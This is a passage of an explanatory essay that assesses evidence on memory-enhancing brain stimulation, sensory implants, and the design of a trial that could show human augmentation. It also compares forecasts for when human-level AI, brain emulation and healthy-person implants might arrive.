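More recent results suggest that the benefit depends on how poor a person's memory is. Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed 61 sessions with 50 epilepsy patients and compared recall of word lists with and without stimulation. Recall rose by 12.4 per cent when stimulation followed a prediction of memory failure, but did not change reliably when stimulation was given at random. The gain was 21.5 per cent among patients who normally recalled less than 30 per cent of the words, and 2.8 per cent among the rest, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The paper shares authors, and probably patients, with the 2018 study, so it is not an independent replication.

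Part of that difference could be due to chance. Someone who happens to do badly on the lists without stimulation will look like they have a poor memory, and will then seem to improve on the lists with stimulation even if the current does nothing. Patients who received random stimulation showed no clear pattern of this kind, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation, but there were only 22 such sessions.

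Michael Kahana, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who worked on both studies, now runs Nia Therapeutics, a company developing a permanent implant. Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026) presents the implant as a treatment for memory loss. The company has tested it in three sheep, where it recorded from 60 channels and could detect whether the animals were moving. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the company plans clinical trials for 2027, and US regulators have given the device "breakthrough" status for memory loss after brain injury. That status can speed up a review but does not mean the device works.

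### How much a healthy person could gain from fewer lapses

Kahana told Penn Today that stimulation improves memory when it arrives during poor function and worsens it when memory is already working well. If that is right, there is a limit to what this method can do for anyone. Suppose a woman remembers a fraction *g* of new words in her good moments and *b* in her poor ones, and spends a fraction *q* of her time in poor moments. On average she remembers

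*m* = *g* − *q*(*g* − *b*)

A perfect device would turn every poor moment into a good one, raising *m* to *g*. If *g* is 60 per cent, *b* is 40 per cent and she spends half her time in poor moments, she would improve from 50 per cent to 60. This would count as augmentation, but the device would never take her beyond her own best. If she lapsed only a tenth of the time, she would improve from 58 per cent to 60, which seems too small a gain to justify brain surgery.

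A device that strengthened memories even in good moments would not have this limit. Hampson's method might do this, and its developers say it has enhanced memory in rodents and monkeys as well as restoring it. The results in people with normal memory are too small and inconsistent to show whether it enhances theirs.

### When stimulation makes memory worse

Many experiments have had the opposite result. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* (2018) lists earlier studies by outcome, including several in which stimulating the hippocampus impaired memory and three in which stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, was followed by improvement.

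The best-known disagreement is over whether stimulating the entorhinal area, the main route into the hippocampus, improves memory. In 2012 Nanthia Suthana and colleagues reported that it helped seven patients learn their way around a virtual town. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues then tested 49 patients and found in 2016 that stimulating this area or the hippocampus impaired memory for both places and words. Both teams compared items learned with and without stimulation in the same patients, so the conflict is not explained by either study lacking a control.

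The exact position of the electrode may explain some of the variation in results. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity* (2017), stimulation on the right side raised the share of portraits that patients remembered by 12 percentage points, while stimulation on the left had no effect. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that stimulating the lateral temporal cortex helped when the electrode was near white matter, the tissue through which long axons run. This makes sense if the benefit depends on reaching a wide network. But researchers have often found these patterns after seeing the results, so a better test would be to choose the positions in advance and predict who will improve.

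The effect of stimulation also depends on the task. Jun, Kim and Chung (2019) reported in *Direct Stimulation of Human Hippocampus During Verbal Associative Encoding* that stimulating the hippocampus while patients learned pairs of words improved their later recollection. By contrast, *Hippocampal stimulation reveals causal role of persistent neural activity*, whose authors include Mamelak and Rutishauser, describes an experiment in which 30 patients held images in mind for a short time. Two seconds of current during that interval made them slower and less accurate than on trials without it. A steady pulse may have disrupted the activity that was holding the image.

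One recent study suggests that a device can improve one kind of memory and leave another unchanged. Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, stimulated the amygdala, which helps to make emotional events memorable, in eight epilepsy patients. The current lasted one second and followed half of the images. The next day they tested memory with a measure that allows for guessing:

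*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts each rate to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Compared with images that no current had followed, *d*′ rose by 0.23 for objects and did not improve for scenes. For someone who correctly recognises 70 per cent of old objects and wrongly "recognises" 20 per cent of new ones, that would raise the first figure to about 77 per cent if the second stayed the same. The evidence for a real difference between objects and scenes is less secure, because a standard test of the difference was not significant and only a second analysis found one.

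The patients could not reliably tell when the current was on, so expectation is unlikely to explain the gain. Researchers could therefore also run a blinded trial of this kind of implant, in which no patient knows whether their device is active.

### Hearing and sight

Implants have done far more for the senses than for memory. The cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received, turns sound into pulses on roughly 12 to 22 electrodes in the inner ear. A healthy ear has about 3,500 inner hair cells for the same task. Many users can still follow speech in a quiet room, because the auditory nerve carries the signals to the brain, which learns to interpret their unfamiliar form. Music and noisy rooms remain difficult. The operation can also destroy any remaining natural hearing, so a person with good hearing would be worse off with the implant.

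Retinal implants have made progress. In October 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues published a trial of PRIMA, a two-millimetre chip, in 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses sends the image to the chip as infrared light, and the chip stimulates the surviving cells of the retina. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before surgery. The trial had no separate control group, and part of the gain may come from the glasses, which can magnify the image. The chip has only 378 pixels, so the vision it provides is far below normal, but it gives people a little useful sight where they had none.

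Implants in the visual cortex could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work, but they are at an earlier stage. UCSB Computer Science's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* (August 2026) describes a system that used deep learning to adjust its stimulation to the responses of one blind participant's cortex. Most earlier devices sent patterns fixed in advance, even though people's brains can respond very differently to the same pattern.

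Neuralink's Blindsight is another cortical implant. US regulators gave it breakthrough status in September 2024, and Musk has said it could eventually surpass natural vision and let people see infrared light. As of December 2026, Neuralink does not appear to have published results from a human trial, so Blindsight is not yet evidence that implants can restore sight, let alone enhance it.

An implant could in principle add a new sense. In 2013 Eric Thomson and colleagues connected an infrared detector to the part of the cortex that handles touch in healthy rats. The rats learned to use it to find a source of infrared light, an ability rats don't normally have. But a person can get the same ability from an infrared camera with a screen, and can put the camera down after using it.

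### Stimulation from outside the skull

Researchers can test healthy people much more easily with devices that need no surgery. Some devices pass a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, though most of it flows through the skin without reaching the brain. Others use magnetic pulses to induce a current in the cortex. Neuroscience News' *Noninvasive Stimulation “Talks” to the Brain’s Memory Center* reports direct evidence that magnetic stimulation can change activity in the hippocampus, but such a change doesn't necessarily improve memory.

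Some experiments have found improvements. In 2014 Jane Wang and colleagues gave 16 healthy adults magnetic stimulation on five consecutive days, and their memory for associations improved more than with sham stimulation. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) applied weak rhythmic currents to the scalps of people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes on each of four days. The participants' recall of word lists improved compared with sham treatment, and the gains lasted at least a month. People who started with lower scores gained more.

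Other evidence is discouraging. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found that a single session of direct-current stimulation had no reliable effect on thinking in healthy adults. Critics disputed how the review combined the studies, but it would probably have detected a large, consistent effect. The positive experiments give some reason to think that a healthy brain can perform slightly better than it normally does, but they do not show that an implant would do more. Anyone selling one would have to show that it works better than a removable device.

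### The trial that would show augmentation

No published study shows that an implant has raised a healthy person above their normal ability. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, calls current memory implants "still largely exploratory" even as treatments. There is even less evidence that implants improve reasoning. In 2021 Ishita Basu and colleagues found that stimulating deep brain fibres made epilepsy patients respond faster on a test of mental control without making more mistakes, but responding faster on a simple test is very different from solving harder problems.

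A trial of augmentation would begin by measuring each volunteer's ability before surgery. After recovery and some months of practice, everyone would do comparable tasks in four conditions, in random order:

| | No outside help | Ordinary screen and AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Implant off | A | B |
| Implant on | C | D |

If C is higher than A, the stimulation helps. For this to count as augmentation, C must also be higher than the volunteer's score before surgery, by more than practice improves the scores of similar people who had no operation. Otherwise, the stimulation might only be making up for harm done by the operation.

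Comparing C with B shows whether the implant is better than the screen and assistant, and for many tasks it will not be. If an implant raised recall of a shopping list from 50 per cent to 60, a photograph of the list would still beat it. The comparison between D and B is more important, because people who buy an implant will not give up their phones. If D is no higher than B, the implant adds nothing to what the same person can already do with ordinary tools. Bostrom's argument against implants implies this test, and none of the memory experiments included it.

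The result would depend on the choice of tasks. Questions about a list of facts would favour the assistant. An implant has a better chance on tasks where looking something up is too slow, or where people have to remember something before they know what to ask. For example, volunteers might meet 30 strangers and talk to them again a week later, or learn a new subject and then find the mistake in an unfamiliar argument. The researchers would also have to test abilities the device is not meant to improve, since a gain in one kind of memory could come with a loss in another.

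Such a trial would need more people than any of the memory studies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gain of *d* standard deviations, measured on the differences between two conditions in the same person, it would need about

*n* = 7.85/*d*²

volunteers. For a modest gain of 0.3, that is 88 people. It would be hard to justify brain surgery on 88 healthy people when the expected benefit is so uncertain. A more acceptable first step would be to run the same comparisons with epilepsy patients who have normal memory and need electrodes anyway. They could already show whether D is higher than B over a few days, although only a permanent implant could show whether the gain lasts.

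## How long each would take: forecasts and their record

The five-step argument ends with a date. People estimate it from trends, surveys and company plans, because neither materialism nor the theory of computation supplies one. For human-level AI alone, the estimates range from 2027 to the next century.

### Older predictions

In 2000, no program could do as well in the imitation game as Turing had predicted fifty years earlier. GPT-4.5 easily did so in 2025, so his prediction was about 25 years too early.

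Turing was right about the hardware. His billion binary digits are 125 megabytes, about the memory of an ordinary personal computer in 2000. But he underestimated the size of the program. Llama 3.1, which interrogators in the 2025 experiment took for human about half the time, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing allowed. When the mathematician Max Newman asked him in a 1952 BBC discussion about a harder test, with no questions barred, Turing said it was at least 100 years away.

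The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more explicit hardware forecast in 1998. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

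Moravec correctly expected cheap machines of this power in the 2020s. A graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second. But nobody can run a human-level mind on it, because Moravec's figure covers only running a finished program, and finding that program takes far more computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which would take Moravec's machine more than 6,000 years.

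Vinge also relied on hardware trends. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He may still be right, though a 25-year range is much more likely to prove correct than a single date.

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 on it. Their rules require each judge to interview each contestant for two hours, so the results of five-minute tests do not settle the bet. With three years left, Kurzweil has a good chance of winning.

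Kurzweil's dates for augmentation look much worse. In 1999 he expected implants that improve memory and reasoning to be available by 2029, and he now expects the link between the neocortex and outside computers in the 2030s. The nearest existing device is Synchron's blood-vessel implant, which conveys only one or two bits a second. He extrapolates from the falling price of computing, but cheaper computing does not make surgery safer or clinical trials shorter.

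In April 2017 Musk told the writer Tim Urban that people with no disability would be able to use a brain interface in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked in patients. That meant 2025 to 2027. US regulators did not allow Neuralink to begin a human trial until May 2023, and the company has not yet announced a recipient with no disability.

### Recent forecasts of AI have often been too slow

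Turing's date for AI was too early, but more recent forecasts have tended to be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18. His own forecasts also underestimated progress.

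Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one exception, a benchmark on which forecasters expected higher scores than the models achieved. It also reports that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath. The near-perfect scores of 2026 therefore count somewhat in their favour, but they could still be wrong about how soon other abilities will follow.

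### One forecaster, two definitions

Forecasters give different dates for human-level machine intelligence depending on how it is defined. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first, yet the different wording produced a date 69 years later. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

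In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general one. The weaker system has to pass a conversational test, do well in exams and learn an old video game. The stronger one also has to assemble a model car, which takes a robot. So part of the four-year difference reflects physical skill, which a purely cognitive definition does not require.

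Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates two standards in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Legg would accept that a system had reached the goal if it passed tests of all the typical tasks and teams with full access then failed to find a weakness in months of searching. His minimal AGI is close to human-level intelligence in the sense that matters for the five-step argument.

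Legg first published his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 at the end of 2011 and repeated it in 2023, as IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reported. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it but thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

A forecast that stays at 50 per cent as its deadline approaches becomes a stronger claim. Suppose Legg had thought in 2011 that AGI, if it had not yet arrived, was equally likely to arrive in each remaining year. A 50 per cent chance over the 17 years to the end of 2028 is about 4 per cent a year. By September 2026 just over two years were left, so without new evidence the chance would have fallen to about 9 per cent. He needed strong evidence that the technology was close to keep his forecast at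 50 per cent.

Inc. Russia reports that Legg has since raised the figure to 65 per cent, after the Riemann proof and other results in November. It does not quote him, so the new figure is less well sourced than the old one.

His colleague Demis Hassabis has changed his dates more often. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, the following May he suggested about 2030, and he now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In January 2026 his definition included inventing a theory as original as general relativity and controlling a body as well as an athlete does. If he still uses that definition, he expects something like Legg's full AGI, with physical skill added, by about the time Legg expects minimal AGI. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus accepts the January definition but argues that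 nobody will meet it this decade, so his disagreement with Hassabis is about the facts rather than the definition.

### Why definitions do not explain the widest gap

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts on when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median year and 2047 as the superforecasters'. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80 per cent. Their forecasts therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050.

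The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a standard at least as high but expects AI to meet it far sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance, depending on the team member, that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They think an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, will probably arrive in 2027. At that point an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI systems. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

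The panel's date is more than 20 years later than the AI Futures date, partly because the panel answered before many of the results of 2026 came out. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from disagreement over whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. The panel's strict definition doesn't explain the gap, because the AI Futures standard is at least as hard to meet.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

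Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts mainly because of METR's investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold.

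In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed. At the time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. They have now kept the model but discarded every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027.

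That date deserves little weight because it depends on the few extreme cases in which a model that did not predict the speed-up happens to match METR's estimate. When Lifland and colleagues also require the model to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moves later. Their simpler methods are easier to assess. One assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, and reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Another extrapolates from AI staff's reports of how much the tools help them, and gives mid-2028.

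In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that these forecasts, like those based on benchmarks, do not match how AI performs on real work. In the companies' internal data, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work.

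How much this matters depends on how fast the real figure grows. If task length doubles every *T* months, it takes

*T* × log₂ 33 ≈ 5 × *T* months

to close a 33-fold gap. If *T* is four months, the delay is about 20 months, but if *T* is a year, it is about five years. Naam reports that OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, but four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend.

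METR and Naam could both be right about the present. A researcher who gives an AI system 100 ten-minute tasks a day may work much faster, even if the system could not run a project alone. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do long projects too, so Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that one will arrive in 2027. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the published version of METR's report omits some of the evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones.

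Mowshowitz takes a middle position. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but says that, unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028.

### Schons's budget for a brain

Forecasts for emulation depend more on money. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons considered the idea of brain emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks that three advances could bring a mouse map down to about five years and $100 million:

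- **Expansion microscopy** swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can trace the neurons.
- **Protein barcodes**, from the non-profit organisation E11 Bio, give each neuron its own colour.
- **PATHFINDER**, Google's tracing software, does most of the correction.

No one has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028.

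An emulation requires more than a map of the brain. Schons estimates that a well-validated model of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, would take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that succeeds, he estimates $1 billion for a mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. Either could easily cost ten times as much. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human another 20 to 50, so his range for a human emulation extends to the 2090s.

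His central budget for emulating a human brain, tens of billions of dollars, also looks optimistic by his own figures. He calculates that if mapping costs simply rose with brain size, the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion. Mapping would have to become considerably cheaper than that for the whole emulation to fit his budget.

The Allen Institute gives almost the same dates, with human emulation "likely a few decades away", but it is describing the report that Schons led. One of the institute's investigators, Anton Arkhipov, co-authored that report, so the institute's dates are not independent support.

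Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not reproduce any particular person. Such an emulation would be enough for human-level intelligence if it could also learn, but it would disappoint people who hope to be copied.

### A healthy volunteer by 2030

Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, said in 2025 that someone "otherwise healthy" would receive an implant in about three or four years. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* gives the company's target as 2030, at least three years later than Musk's 2017 estimate. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, and US regulators allow only investigational use of the implant in patients with severe neurological conditions.

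If Neuralink meets its target, it will show that a regulator will permit the operation and that a healthy person will accept it, but that person may not be able to do anything with the implant that they couldn't do with a mouse. Proving a benefit requires a trial comparing the implant with ordinary tools, and surgeons would first need to check a handful of people for complications. If they implanted the first volunteer in 2030, that check might take a year. Recruiting and operating on about 90 more people might take another year, followed by six months for recovery and practice and a year to test whether the gains last. Results would come around 2034, even if the first design worked.

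Establishing long-term safety would take longer still. Silicone breast implants are a useful precedent because many healthy people choose them. US regulators approved them in 2006 but required the makers to follow tens of thousands of women for ten years.

### The dates side by side

| Who | When stated | Date given | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI** | | | |
| Turing | 1950 | about 2000 | fooling about 30% of interrogators after five minutes |
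| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | greater-than-human intelligence |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2020s | cheap hardware as powerful as a brain |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | by 2029 | passing a Turing test |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 or 2116 | every task, or every occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | beating 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
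| Metaculus | July 2026 | 2028 or 2032 | a weak or a strong set of tests |
| Legg | 2011 to 2026 | 50% by 2028 (reportedly now 65%) | the cognitive tasks most people do |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | all human cognitive abilities |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| **Brain emulation** | | | |
| Schons | 2026 | 2029–2034 | a validated fly or fish model |
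| Schons | 2026 | 2030s | a convincing mouse model |
| Schons | 2026 | late 2040s, perhaps 20–50 years later | a generic human model |
| **Augmentation** | | | |
| Musk | 2017 | 2025–2027 | an interface usable by people with no disability |
| Kurzweil | recent | 2030s | a neocortex linked to outside computers |
| Neuralink | 2026 | by 2030 | an implant in one healthy person |

### Which would come first

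Most of these dates put AI ahead of human brain emulation. The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed in 2025 likewise expected the first conscious machine to come from machine learning, although they judged brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience. Their median estimate was a 50 per cent chance that conscious machines would exist by 2050, and 89 per cent thought such machines were unlikely to arrive before AGI.

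If AI does come first, it could help with the other two. How much time it could save differs from step to step:

| Step | How AI could help | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing brain tissue | finding better chemical recipes | chemicals soaking in and gels setting |
| Imaging | controlling the microscopes | scanning every block or slice |
| Tracing neurons | doing nearly all the work | very little |
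| Discovering how synapses change | choosing experiments, fitting models | waiting for animals to learn and forget |
| Brain surgery | planning, guiding robots | recovery |
| Clinical trials | designing the trial, analysing results | recruitment, practice and follow-up |

More money would shorten some of these delays. The Wellcome Trust's plan for imaging a mouse brain called for 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so the same method would need 240,000 microscope-years, which 48,000 microscopes could finish in five years. An AI system that designed a cheaper microscope would greatly reduce the cost.

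Other delays do not shrink this way. To find out whether an emulated mouse forgets at the right rate over six months, researchers have to observe real mice for six months. A study that follows a thousand volunteers for a year cannot show what an implant does in its tenth year.

Inc. Russia says that AI cannot shorten real experiments in biology. This is true of a single experiment, but a research programme usually takes many rounds, each depending on the last, and AI could reduce the number of rounds. A programme that needs ten six-month rounds takes five years. If an AI system chose experiments well enough to finish in three, the programme would take 18 months. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole emulation process, because it has dozens of steps in sequence and much of the skill comes from years of work at the bench. His caution is reasonable for the next decade,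 but it's harder to apply to machines that outperform top experts, since nobody knows how many rounds they would need.

The slower AI forecasts leave time for the partnership that Licklider hoped for. If an implant proved useful in the mid-2030s and AGI arrived in 2050, augmented people would have about 15 years in which their help might matter. If AI Futures is right, machines could surpass the best experts before Neuralink has operated on its first healthy volunteer. Emulation could compete with other kinds of AI only if AI progress were very slow or governments or companies stopped it.

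Deliberately stopping AI development is one of Chalmers's defeaters, and Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a much slower pace. A pause on training new AI models would not stop surgeons and microscopists from working, so augmentation could arrive before human-level AI. Emulation could also catch up to some extent, unless the pause restricted the large computing clusters that a human emulation would need.
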